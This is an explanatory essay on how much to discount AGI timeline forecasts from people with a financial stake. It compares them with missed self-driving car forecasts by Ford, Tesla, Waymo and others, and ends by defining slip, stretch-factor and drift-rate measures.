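# How far to discount AGI timelines from people with a financial stake: lessons from self-driving car forecasts

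## Why a stake in the outcome matters, and why driverless cars are the usual comparison

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. Governments, investors and workers already plan around guesses about when it will arrive, and many of the most widely reported guesses come from the heads of the companies trying to build it. These people know more than almost anyone about the state of the technology, but they also gain money, staff and influence if the public believes them. People who want to know how much to discount these forecasts usually look at driverless cars. Companies and experts began predicting dates for driverless cars in about 2012, and most of those dates were missed.

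Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave one of the shortest AGI forecasts. In interviews for Heath's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026), a TIME article, he estimated that OpenAI would declare AGI achieved internally by December 2026, according to the newsletter issue *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (Latent Space, 2026). In August 2016, Ford announced that it intended to have a high-volume, fully autonomous vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals in ride-sharing service in 2021, in a press release that Electrek (2016) reprinted. No such car was in service at the end of 2021.

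Ford and OpenAI both stood to gain from predicting an early date, and both did. Ford's miss doesn't show that Altman is wrong. When a forecaster has such a stake, how much later than the stated date should we expect the event? And how much of that gap is due to the stake, rather than to difficulties that misled everyone, including people with nothing to sell?

### AGI, timelines and the people who give them

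A timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or some other stated level of AI, will arrive. Speakers define AGI differently, so it is safest to read each forecast by its speaker's own definition. OpenAI has described AGI as a "system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", while Altman has also called it a "magic intelligence in the sky", as the news site Futurism noted. In September 2025 Altman pointed to 2030 for "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do", Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported for Fortune. His date may have moved from 2030 to 2026 over the next eleven months, but the two statements describe different events, and a model could do some things that people can't while still doing most paid work badly.

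The two forecasts also differ in who decides whether the event has happened. Anyone on the right street could have seen Ford's car, whereas OpenAI would be judging its own system if it declared AGI internally. Latent Space normally avoids AGI dates for this sort of reason, calling such talk "ill defined and unaccountable".

An interested party is a forecaster who gains or loses materially depending on what others believe about the date. An investor who has quietly bet on early AGI has a financial reason to get the date right. The pull towards a convenient answer starts when the investor can profit by persuading other people, for instance by selling them shares.

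An outside forecaster, such as an academic answering a survey or a volunteer in a forecasting tournament, has little or no material stake in the date. Such forecasters often have a small stake, because universities, think tanks and nonprofits in a sense sell advice, and more people want advice about a technology that seems both powerful and close.

Driving has a more settled vocabulary. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). Three cases matter for judging forecasts:

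- Driver assistance (Levels 1 and 2). The software may steer and brake, but a person has to watch the road the whole time and be ready to take over, as the carmakers' trade group explains in the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. Someone who stops paying attention is still the driver.
- Driverless operation inside a mapped area (Level 4). Nobody in the car is responsible for driving, but the system works only in the places and conditions that its engineers designed it for. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the example of a particular neighborhood in good weather.
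- Driving anywhere (Level 5). The system has no such limits.

At Level 3, which falls between the first two cases, the system drives but a person must take over when prompted. A level describes the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at several levels. SAE International pointed out in an earlier summary that the levels don't imply an order of arrival on the market. A company can aim straight for Level 4, as Ford did. "Self-driving" in a headline could mean any of the three cases, and a company can meet its date for one while missing it by many years for another.

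### What a forecaster can gain from a date

The most obvious stake is the share price, including the price at which a private company sells shares to raise money. Suppose an investor discounts future money at 15% a year. A payoff of $100 is worth about $66 today if it is three years away, and about $25 if it is ten years away. A company that persuades the investor to expect the payoff in three years instead of ten becomes worth about 2.7 times as much to that investor, even if it hasn't built anything yet. A company that spends far more than it earns has to make this case at every funding round. When Altman wrote in early 2025 that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI", Futurism observed that the claim suited the company's business proposition, since OpenAI was asking for ever more money and computing power to build it.

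Other stakes work through different audiences:

- Product sales. A customer choosing a supplier for several years cares about next year's product as well as this year's. In September 2026, with OpenAI's Astra model due any day, Altman promised "much, much, much more capable models coming soon" in an interview for Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). A carmaker can go further and charge today for a feature that it says software will complete later.
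- Recruitment. Engineers like to join a project that is about to work, particularly if part of their pay is in shares. Ford's 2016 announcement of a date was also an announcement that it would double its Silicon Valley staff, in a field where, as Sage and Lienert (2016), in *Ford plans self-driving car for ride share fleets in 2021*, noted, rivals had already made inroads.
- Influence on policy. An official who thinks AGI is two years away has a reason to consult the people building it, and perhaps to help them get power plants and chips. Altman spoke to Axios at a G20 innovation summit, in the same week that the US commerce secretary interviewed him.
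- Reputation. A person who called the date early looks far-sighted, and a person who has committed to a date in public finds it awkward to retreat. Reputation can also restrain a forecaster, since a missed date is embarrassing, but only if somebody keeps score.

All of these stakes can also favor late dates. A scientist who has argued for a decade that current methods will stall loses standing if they don't. A founder raising money for a rival method needs investors to believe that the leading one is near its limit. A software company whose customers might wait for AI instead of renewing their contracts would like them to expect a long wait. Some older AI researchers remember the "AI winters", when funders withdrew after inflated promises, and regard long timelines as the respectable position because they fear another collapse. The same company may even want investors to think powerful AI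 is close and regulators to think the dangerous kind is far off.

So a skeptic is not necessarily an outside forecaster, and a listener has to work out which way each speaker's stake pulls. The heads of the leading AI companies probably have a net incentive to predict early dates, because they depend so heavily on raising money. But we can't infer from their incentives how large the resulting error is.

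### How missed car dates became an argument about AGI

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, made the incentive argument at length in a 2019 post, "The AI Timelines Scam". Taylor argued that predictions of AGI arriving soon attract funding, that fear of a rival building it first attracts more, and that people who doubt the predictions have reasons to stay quiet. Taylor also criticized secrecy about the reasons for short timelines. Outsiders can't check a claim when the reasons for it are hidden, though some researchers held that publishing them could speed up dangerous work.

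Some readers objected to the word "scam" because it suggests lying, and the post mostly described honest people reasoning under pressure. Taylor replied that Bernie Madoff's huge pyramid scheme worked the same way whatever Madoff admitted to himself. This is a fair reply if the question is whether to trust these people's conclusions, but it doesn't help decide whether to blame them.

A more damaging objection was that someone could write an equally persuasive essay about pressures towards long timelines. Many of the people who then expected AGI soon worked at nonprofits, and some of the critics were professors with reputations to protect. Listing the incentives on one side doesn't show which side is further from the truth. Taylor replied that the post never claimed that the opposite of what business believes must be right.

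Six years later, a commenter on the post who worked professionally with deep learning admitted having been much too pessimistic about AI's practical and economic effects. The commenter also granted that the promoters, whatever their incentives, had been right in 2019 that people underrated AI. Taylor may well have described the promoters' motives correctly, but those motives turned out to be a poor guide to what the technology would do.

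In 2019, hardly any prominent AGI forecasts had come due, so nobody could say how much a financial stake distorts a forecast date. Forecasts for driverless cars soon did come due. Ford had named 2021, and MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car* reported that BMW had already promised an entirely autonomous vehicle by the same year. When these dates and others passed, people who doubted AGI forecasts began to cite them.

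People compare AGI with driverless cars to make two arguments that are easy to confuse. The first is that driving seems a narrower task than everything people do with their minds, so if machines still couldn't drive everywhere in 2023, there is little reason to expect AGI by 2035. The second is about the people making the forecasts. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said almost every year from 2015 that full autonomy was about a year away, and critics suspect that the heads of AI companies will likewise keep saying AGI is the same number of years away. The first argument depends on how closely driving resembles other intellectual work, but the second would keep some force even if the two technologies had nothing in common, because it rests on how people talk when they have something to sell.

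Driverless cars are a better comparison than tobacco or cryptocurrency, which critics sometimes use instead. Tobacco executives misled the public about harm rather than predicting when a product would work, and promises about a cryptocurrency's future are often too vague to check on a particular date. Carmakers named a year and described a physical event, so their forecasts could be checked. Engineers, academics and forecasters with much less at stake also predicted when driverless cars would arrive. If they missed by about as much as the companies, the financial stake explains little of the error.

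### Sincerity, bias and information

Arguments about AI companies' timelines tend to conflate three questions: whether the speaker is sincere, whether the speaker is biased, and whether the statement is informative. A speaker can be sincere but biased, and still say something informative.

A forecast is sincere if the speaker actually expects the event by the date given. Ford's looks fairly sincere. The company put $75 million into Velodyne, a maker of laser sensors (Korosec, 2016, *Ford Is Planning To Mass Produce Self-Driving Taxis By 2021*). It also bought an Israeli machine-learning company, and Sage and Lienert reported that it was tripling its investment in semi-autonomous systems. Until then Ford had made modest claims about self-driving cars, and its chief executive, Mark Fields, said it was not in a race to be first. If Ford had only wanted a headline, it could have got one for less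 money. Its managers probably thought 2021 was achievable, but they were wrong.

Bias is a tendency to err in one direction over many forecasts. Optimists are more likely than pessimists to found companies and to win backing from boards and investors, and they then spend their days among colleagues who made the same bet. Even if they all reported their beliefs honestly, their dates would still be too early on average. One miss can't establish bias, because an unbiased forecaster, who picks a date that the event is equally likely to come before or after, will still pick too early a date half the time. Detecting bias requires a run of forecasts with known outcomes, and attributing it to the stake also requires forecasts of the same events by people without one.

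A statement carries information only if the speaker would have said something else had the facts been different. A forecaster who always names half the true waiting time is heavily biased, but a listener who knows about the bias can double the figure and get the right answer. A listener learns nothing from a forecaster who says "two years" every January regardless of what happened in the laboratory, even though that forecaster may be sincere and will be right once.

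It is hard to know how far to discount forecasts from insiders at AI companies, because they have both a financial stake and private knowledge. "Take our word for it", Altman told Axios about the models to come. He had presumably seen results that the public had not, which is a good reason to listen to him but also meant that listeners couldn't check what he said. Similarly, someone who wants to know how fast cars will be in five years would need to ask the car industry, and then adjust its answer to allow for its stake.

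The right response depends on what is wrong with the forecast. If the speaker doesn't believe the date, what the company does with its own money is a better guide than what it says. If the date is biased, it needs correcting, usually to a later one. If the speaker would have made the same forecast in any circumstances, the listener should ignore it and rely on the remaining evidence, which could also support an early date. Skeptics most often go wrong in this last case, by treating a worthless forecast of early AGI as evidence that AGI is far away.

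## What companies forecast for driverless cars, and what happened

Finding out whether a company's dates are merely too early or carry no information at all requires collecting its forecasts and checking them. This is hard because executives mostly talked about driverless cars in loose language, on stages and earnings calls. Two careful people can score the same remark in opposite ways, so it helps to write down exactly what the speaker claimed before looking up what happened.

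### From a remark to a claim with a score

A scorer needs to record eight things about each forecast:

- The speaker, and whether the speaker is talking about their own company's product or the whole industry. A carmaker's chief executive can be right that somebody will offer driverless rides by 2020 and wrong that the carmaker will.
- The day on which the speaker first gave the date, from the earliest report. Articles often repeat a date years afterwards, which makes an old five-year forecast look like a fresh two-year one.
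- The event: whether the car will assist a driver, drive itself inside a mapped area, or drive itself anywhere.
- The place and the scale. Ten cars in Phoenix and a million cars across the country are very different forecasts.
- The date by which the event should happen. "Next year" gives the speaker until December 31 of that year, and a range gives the speaker until its later end.
- The speaker's confidence, in the speaker's own words.
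- Any conditions, such as approval by regulators.
- Whether the date is a goal, which the speaker is working towards, or a forecast, which the speaker believes.

Musk made the best-known promise in the field on April 22, 2019, at a Tesla event for investors, and TechCrunch reported it the same day. He felt "very confident predicting" that Tesla would have robotaxis, meaning driverless cars that carry paying passengers, in the following year. He added that "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road". Coded in full, the statement looks like this:

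| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Speaker | Elon Musk, chief executive of Tesla, on Tesla's own product |
| Day | April 22, 2019 |
| Event | Teslas carrying paying passengers with nobody in the car responsible for driving |
| Place and scale | Some jurisdictions but not all; more than a million cars |
| Date | December 31, 2020 (he also said "maybe a year and three months", which would be July 2020) |
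| Confidence | "Very confident"; "for sure" |
| Conditions | Regulators' approval, which limits where the cars run |
| Goal or forecast | Forecast |
| Outcome | Missed |

The statement contains two claims that are better scored separately. The weaker claim is that at least one driverless Tesla taxi would be working somewhere by the end of 2020. Tesla first carried passengers in a driverless taxi in January 2026. The stronger claim is the million cars. On December 4, 2026, Tesla had 1,958 vehicles on the register of automated vehicles in Texas, where it has most of its driverless service.

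Musk's forecast set a date for the software as well as the hardware. He said at the same event that the cars would not need a driver's oversight by the second quarter of 2020, so "robotaxis on the road" can't be read as cars that had the right hardware and were waiting for software, even though Tesla had been saying since 2016 that all its new cars had such hardware. His condition about regulators would excuse the miss only if regulators had been what stopped Tesla. Waymo, the driverless-car company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020, so at least one state would have let Tesla do the same if its cars had been ready.

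Goals are harder to score fairly than forecasts. In October 2016 Musk described a hands-off drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 as a goal, but also said that he felt "pretty good about this goal". Excluding every goal would let companies avoid being wrong by calling their forecasts goals, while counting every goal as a belief would make managers who set tight deadlines to hurry their engineers look like terrible forecasters. The best compromise is probably to include the goals, label them, and check whether they did any worse than the forecasts.

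### Fifteen company forecasts

People now quote many of these forecasts without their original wording. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) lists 31 forecasts of self-driving cars, but gives only who made each forecast, the year they made it and the year they predicted. Seven of the fifteen forecasts below come from that list, and for those seven the only description of the predicted event is "self-driving".

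| Forecaster and year | Claim | Due | Position at the due date | Where the claim comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google (Sergey Brin), 2012 | Ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars | 2017 | Driverless tests near Phoenix; no public rides | Remarks at the signing of California's self-driving law |
| Nissan, 2013 | Several self-driving models ready for sale | 2020 | None on sale | Company event in California |
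| Audi, 2014 | Self-driving | 2017 | None on sale | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2014 | Self-driving | 2024 | None on sale, though Waymo ran driverless Jaguars | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders |
| Google (Chris Urmson), 2015 | Urmson's 11-year-old son won't need a driver's license (goal) | Late 2019 | Driverless rides for a few selected people near Phoenix | TED talk |
| Volkswagen, 2016 | Self-driving | 2019 | None on sale | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders |
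| Baidu, 2016 | Self-driving | 2019 | No driverless service open to the public | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders |
| Delphi and Mobileye, 2016 | Self-driving | 2019 | None on sale | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders |
| BMW, 2016 | A fully autonomous car in production | 2021 | None | Announcement with Intel and Mobileye |
| Ford, 2016 | High-volume car with no steering wheel or pedals, in ride-sharing service (goal) | 2021 | None | Press release |
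| Lyft (John Zimmer), 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars | 2021 | Human drivers still gave nearly all rides | Essay by Zimmer |
| Audi, 2017 | Self-driving | 2020 | None on sale | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders |
| Nvidia, 2017 | Self-driving | 2021 | Waymo's service near Phoenix; none on sale | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders |
| GM Cruise, 2017 | Robotaxi service at scale in dense cities | 2019 | No public service | Presentation to investors |
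| Waymo, 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars and up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans | Early 2020s | Far fewer; 4,488 vehicles of all kinds in November 2026 | Announcements in March and May |

None of the fifteen forecasts clearly came true on time. Nvidia's and Jaguar Land Rover's are the most arguable, because members of the public could ride in a driverless car by 2021 and in a driverless Jaguar by 2024, though neither company would have had much to do with the driving.

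The forecasts missed in different ways, though. Google's project was late, but it did deliver. In October 2017, five years and a few weeks after Brin spoke, Waymo began testing minivans with no safety driver in Chandler, Arizona. Selected riders got driverless trips in November 2019, and the general public around Phoenix got them in October 2020. By early 2026 the service covered ten metropolitan areas. Brin was therefore almost exactly right if he meant the first time the car would drive alone, about three years early if he meant use by ordinary people in one area, and much too early if he meant ordinary people everywhere. His score depends more on which of these events the scorer chooses than on any other scoring decision.

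Ford's forecast failed more completely, because its car never went into service. Lyft made the boldest forecast about scale, that driverless cars would provide most of the trips on a national network, and in 2021 it was far short of that. Cruise, General Motors' driverless subsidiary, planned to launch in 2019 but postponed in July of that year, and first gave the public driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022. It was about as late as Google had been, though it had forecast much less far ahead.

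Waymo published large numbers for its planned fleet without quite forecasting anything. "Up to 20,000" cars is true of 300 cars, or of none. A reader in 2018 would still have expected close to 20,000, and many more once the minivans arrived. In November 2026, Waymo's whole fleet was about 5% of the two maximums combined. The plan failed badly if scored on the impression it left, although it can't fail if scored on its literal wording. It seems fairest to record the maximum, mark the statement as a goal, and leave it out of any average.

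A score of zero out of fifteen also overstates how bad company forecasts were in general. People remember these forecasts because they were bold and wrong. A carmaker that expected driverless cars in the 2030s, or gave no date, had little to announce, so anyone collecting forecasts later would find little from it. Still, the fifteen show that large, well-informed companies with the money to test their ideas could forecast roughly the same dates, 2019 to 2021, and nearly all be wrong.

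### Regrading a list of 31 forecasts

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their essay for a contest on AGI forecasts. They used the list to argue that early demonstrations mislead people into expecting a reliable product within a few years. They estimated a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labor. Sanders was working at OpenAI when the essay came out, and OpenAI stood to gain from the opposite conclusion.

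Their list starts with a 1940 book, *Magic Motorways*, which expected self-driving by 1960, and ends with a forecast that Musk made in 2023 for the same year. They graded 27 of the 31 forecasts "Overoptimistic" and the other four "Unknown", because those four were not yet due. Three of the four have come due since:

- Musk's forecast for 2023 missed on any reading.
- Jaguar Land Rover's forecast for 2024 missed if it meant a car for sale.
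- A US transportation secretary's forecast for 2025 missed if it meant widespread use. It arguably came true if it meant that people would be getting around in driverless cars, since Waymo alone gave about 15 million rides that year.

The remaining forecast, by Uber's chief executive, runs to 2030. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took some of the predictions to imply "widespread" or "available for sale". On that reading, 30 forecasts have now failed and one is still open.

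They acknowledged that a reader who doesn't make that assumption could count test programs and pilot taxi services as successes for some of the rows. If the event is only that the public can ride in a driverless car somewhere, it happened in October 2020, and about six rows change from miss to hit. These include a Waymo director's 2014 forecast of 2017 to 2020, an Intel executive's forecast of 2022 and a Stanford panel's forecast of 2020. About 24 of the 30 rows are still misses. The looser rule helps few of the companies' forecasts about their own products, because Waymo's service in Phoenix doesn't fulfill a forecast by Nissan or Audi about its own cars.

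Skeptics' successes are ambiguous in the same way. Allyn-Feuer cites as evidence of good judgment a 2016 prediction that Level 4 cars, which drive themselves within a limited area, would not be commercialized or close to it by 2021. But Waymo was offering Level 4 rides to the public in 2020. The prediction was right about the carmakers whose claims prompted it, but wrong, or at best debatable, about the technology.

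The list's total is weaker evidence than it looks, for two reasons. Eight of the 31 rows are Musk's, and Ford and Audi have two each, so the list contains only 22 separate forecasters. Also, the row for 1993 gives the view of just 25% of the AI experts in a 1973 survey, so its failure doesn't show that most of them were wrong. A measure of how wrong companies tend to be should exclude that row, the other forecasts from before 2010, and the forecasters who weren't companies, and should count Musk once.

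### The companies that gave up

Some of the forecasts can no longer come true as intended, because the companies that made them stopped developing self-driving cars. Uber stopped in 2020 and Lyft in 2021. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed, shut down in 2022. It had been the most likely supplier of the car that Ford had promised for 2021.

Cruise lasted longest of the four and got furthest. It was carrying passengers in San Francisco without drivers by October 2023, when one of its cars hit and dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended its permits and Cruise halted its driverless service. In December 2024, five years after the date in Cruise's forecast, General Motors stopped funding robotaxis.

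Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, writing after the first three of these exits, treated them as important evidence. They estimated that the industry had spent about $100 billion in a decade and reported that the valuations of self-driving startups fell 81% in the two years to October 2022. They argued that nobody was better placed to predict success than the companies and their investors, many of whom had given up. They also considered it a bad sign that Alphabet, Google's parent, had sought outside money for Waymo at a valuation of only $30 billion.

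In February 2026 Waymo raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion. Bloomberg reported that $13 billion of that came from Alphabet, so outside investors had only a modest part in setting the valuation, but Waymo's service was real and growing. The people with the most information and money at risk had been too optimistic in 2016, and many of them became too pessimistic in 2022. Quitting is a more credible signal than a press release because the company gives up more, and it is evidence about that company. But the decisions by Uber, Lyft and Ford to quit turned out to be weak evidence about whether a better-funded rival could make the technology work.

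Forecasts are also harder to score when companies stop developing driverless cars. If Ford never builds its car, the error in its forecast will keep growing by a year every year. Uber's 2030 forecast could still come true even though Uber no longer develops the cars, because other companies can supply them. Scoring only the companies still developing driverless cars will leave out the worst forecasts.

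### Tesla from 2013 to 2026

Musk gave more dated forecasts than anyone else in the industry, which makes Tesla the only company with enough of them to study as a series. These are some of the main ones:

| When | What Musk forecast | Due | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2013 | Cars drive 90% of miles by themselves | 2016 | Missed |
| October 2014 | Passengers can sleep until they arrive | 2023 | Missed |
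| October 2015 | Full autonomy, as far as the technology goes | 2018 | Missed |
| December 2015 | Complete autonomy | 2017 | Missed |
| October 2016 | Los Angeles to New York without touching the controls (goal) | 2017 | Missed |
| April 2019 | A million robotaxis | 2020 | Missed |
| July 2020 | Basic functions of Level 5, driving anywhere | 2020 | Missed |
| January 2021 | More reliable than a human driver | 2021 | Missed |
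| July 2023 | Full self-driving at Level 4 or 5 | 2023 | Missed |
| January 2025 | Paid unsupervised service in Austin | June 2025 | Launched with safety monitors |
| April 2025 | Millions of Teslas driving fully autonomously | Late 2026 | Out of reach |
| January 2026 | Fully autonomous cars in a quarter to half of the US, and dozens of major cities | End of 2026 | Eight metropolitan areas in early December |

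Between September 2013 and January 2026, Musk made at least 37 predictions with deadlines about Tesla's automated driving and the cars built for it. Three are not due until the end of December 2026. Of the other 34, three came true, three partly came true and 28 missed. The success rate is 9%, or 18% if the partly correct predictions are counted in full.

The three successes were all narrow. In June 2025 a car drove itself about 15 miles from the factory to a buyer's home, a day before the date Musk had given earlier that month. The other two concern the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. Musk said in October 2024 that it would be in production in 2026, and in January 2026 that production would start in April. Production did start in April, but very slowly. The partial successes were hands-off steering on highways in 2015, the release of Tesla's supervised driving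 software to every North American customer who had paid for it in 2022, and the Austin launch.

Most of the 28 misses are the same forecast, that the car will soon drive itself without supervision, repeated as each deadline approached, so they are not 28 separate pieces of evidence. In October 2014 Musk expected people to be able to sleep in their cars in 2023, which gave the engineers about nine years, but they missed that date too. A year later he expected full autonomy in 2018, and two months after that in 2017. His forecasts became more aggressive as Tesla began to sell driver assistance, and from then on he rarely put full autonomy more than two years away.

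Elon Musk sometimes admitted that his forecasts had been wrong. In July 2023, he said of a forecast for the end of that year, "I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time." Investors sued over earlier statements, and a judge dismissed the suit in 2024.

#### What Tesla delivered

In January 2025, Musk forecast that Tesla would open a driverless service in Austin that June. This forecast was more accurate than those he had made over the previous decade, which were off by years. The service opened on June 22, but only to invited customers, and it was not yet driverless because each car had an employee in the front passenger seat who could press a button to stop it. Tesla began to remove these monitors in January 2026, about seven months later than Musk had forecast.

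He had also said in October 2024 that unsupervised driving would start in Texas and California in 2025. It started in Texas within weeks of the deadline, but in the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla still had a safety driver in every car in November 2026.

After Austin, Tesla opened unsupervised service in Dallas and Houston in April 2026, in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July, and in Fort Worth and San Antonio in November. The Cybercab started taking passengers in Austin in September and in Dallas in November. Sina Auto's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026), citing Tesla's own safety report, says the company's robotaxis had covered 10 million driverless miles by December 2026. Tesla's figures also show no injuries between January 22 and October 18. US regulators were looking into allegations that the cars ignored school-zone speed limits.

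Tesla now runs a driverless service on cameras alone, which some people said it could never do, but the service is small compared with what Musk forecast. Its eight service areas cover about 1,600 square miles in total. Even if everyone in those eight metropolitan areas could use it, it would reach about a tenth of Americans, while in January he forecast a quarter to half. The service has not reached the forecast "dozens of major cities" either, with a few weeks of the year left. Millions of autonomous Teslas were forecast for the second half of 2026, but the Texas register listed fewer than 2,000 in early December, and some of those may not have been carrying passengers.

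Musk seems to have become fairly accurate about the next city and the next few months, but to have remained far too optimistic about scale. Judging all his forecasts together would hide this difference.

#### The forecasts for 2027

Tesla owns almost all of its robotaxis, but most people who bought a car on the strength of these forecasts care about when their own car will drive without them watching it. Musk said in July 2025 that this would happen in some places by the end of that year. In October 2026 Tesla promised it for 2027. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, noted that the company promised unsupervised driving in customers' cars but skipped one of the five most popular shareholder questions, about upgrades for cars with Hardware 3, an older Tesla computer. Anyone scoring the forecast has to decide now which cars count,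 because Tesla could meet the date for new cars while people who paid for the feature years ago still don't have it.

On December 3, 2026, Musk told shareholders near Austin that he was 99% confident that Tesla's unsupervised systems would work "everywhere on Earth next year" (Ehsan, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*, 2026). He said the technology's availability would depend on regulators' approval, according to Sky News Arabia's *ماسك يتوقع انتشار سيارات "تسلا" ذاتية القيادة عالميا في 2027* (2026).

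Most of this forecast is easy to code: the speaker is Musk, the day is December 3, 2026, the place is the whole world, the deadline is December 31, 2027, and the confidence is, unusually, given as a number. The event is harder to code because "work" could mean two things. It could mean that customers can use the system, in which case a single country's refusal to permit it would make the forecast false, or void if the condition excuses it. The supervised version had approval in nine EU countries by the third quarter of 2026, so the legal position alone makes the forecast very unlikely to come true in this sense by the end of 2027. "Work" could also mean that the software could handle any road on Earth if permitted, which nobody outside Tesla can easily check. Musk has forecast something close to this, on and off, since 2015.

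Musk was much more careful a few minutes later, when a shareholder asked about owning a Cybercab. This answer involved a practical commitment, because Tesla had said in November that it would sell the cars to individuals by the end of 2026, for about $30,000 and then about $300 a month. Musk now said that the company was being "a little bit slow" about it, because the car has no controls and an owner would be stuck outside the mapped areas where it runs. "We have to be careful about the expansion", he said. Owners wouldn't have this problem if the system were about to work everywhere. Ehsan, who noticed the same gap between the two answers, put Tesla's market value at $1.68 trillion, much of which depends on autonomy.

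### Waymo and its target for the end of 2026

Waymo's early forecasts were as wrong as most, but it went on to build by far the larger service. It launched a taxi service in Phoenix in December 2018 with safety drivers in most of the cars, and opened it to the public without them in October 2020. Growth was slow for several years, then fast. Waymo gave 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025, more than 400,000 in early February 2026 and 500,000 in late March, according to FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company. By November it was driving about 6 million miles a week without a driver. Tesla has driven fewer driverless miles since it began than Waymo drives in two weeks at that rate.

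Counts of the cities Waymo serves vary by source. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reported 13 operating areas in November, while Alphabet's chief executive had spoken of 15 major cities in October. Tesla can claim a lead in one place, Texas, where its registered fleet passed Waymo's on November 10, by 1,302 vehicles to 1,297. Registration only permits a car to operate, though, and doesn't show that it is carrying passengers.

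Waymo's most important current forecast dates from the end of 2025. The company had begun giving more than a million rides a month that spring, and it was "on a path to hit" a million a week by the end of 2026, according to Waymo's *Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth* (2025). This forecast is almost ideal for scoring because it gives a single quantity and a date, and Waymo reports that quantity. However, "on a path" could describe a goal or a belief, and other reports treated it as a target. The same post was vaguer about expansion, with "early groundwork" in more than 20 additional cities during 2026, which almost any amount of activity could satisfy.

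When Waymo gave the target, it needed to grow about two and a half times in a year, roughly as much as it had grown the year before. It was halfway to the target by the end of March. Alphabet then gave no weekly number on its earnings calls in July or October, and on November 17 a spokesperson still gave the figure as "over half a million".

Some of that is probably reticence, because other measures kept rising. Weekly driverless miles grew by about 50% between the second quarter and late November. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, a record of about 357,000 a week, according to data it must file with the state's utilities regulator. But nearly half the miles in those filings were empty, so miles overstate the growth in rides. FutureSearch guessed that the true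 figure in November was between 550,000 and 700,000 rides a week.

On November 5 three driverless Waymos entered a construction zone on a California freeway, and on November 6 another tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the only places it offered them, but kept running on city streets. The ban lasts until Waymo shows the department that it has fixed the fault, and neither side has given a date.

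Waymo then filed two safety recalls, which for software usually mean a compulsory update rather than taking cars off the road. One dealt with closed freeway lanes and the other with manual traffic control (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). In the second case, cars failed to stay stopped when police signaled by hand, and the recalls covered all 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

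Waymo's cars had already driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, which led to the recall described in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, and the company had paused freeway trips from May to July. Six years after Waymo opened its service to the public, its cars still mishandled temporary road layouts and human hand signals. Engineers can't list all such rare situations in advance, and these situations were a large part of why the forecasts of 2016 failed.

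Waymo now looks almost certain to miss its target of a million rides a week by the date it set. Alphabet will give the figure with its next results, in late January or early February 2027. FutureSearch's median forecast is 650,000, with a 10% chance of more than 880,000. Waymo also lost a couple of days of service to storms in the Bay Area in late November, and new Hyundai vehicles were not due to join the fleet until December.

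## Measuring the error and separating out the part due to a stake

Waymo will probably reach a million rides a week some months late, and Ford will probably never build the car it promised for 2021. If we only count missed dates, we treat these two forecasts the same. To work out a discount, we need to know how large each error was, and how large the errors were when people with no financial stake forecast the same events.

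### Slip, stretch factor and drift rate

The simplest measure is the slip, in years:

slip = actual date − forecast date

A slip of one year is a small error in a ten-year forecast and a huge one in a forecast for next month. The stretch factor allows for this by comparing two waits, both counted from the day of the forecast:

stretch factor = (actual date − day of forecast) ÷ (forecast date − day of forecast)

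A stretch factor of 1 means the forecast was exactly right, and 2 means the event took twice as long as forecast. Medians summarize stretch factors better than averages. Factors of 0.5 and 2 are equally large errors in opposite directions, but they average 1.25, which makes the forecasts look too early on the whole.

The drift rate compares two forecasts of the same event, made at different times:

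drift rate = (later forecast's date − earlier forecast's date) ÷ (years between the two forecasts)

Someone who said in 2020 that an event would come in 2025, and in 2024 that it would come in 2027, pushed the date back two years over four years, a drift rate of 0.5. Someone who always says "two years away" has a drift rate of 1. A listener can calculate the drift rate before the event happens, so it is the only one of the three measures that works for AGI today.

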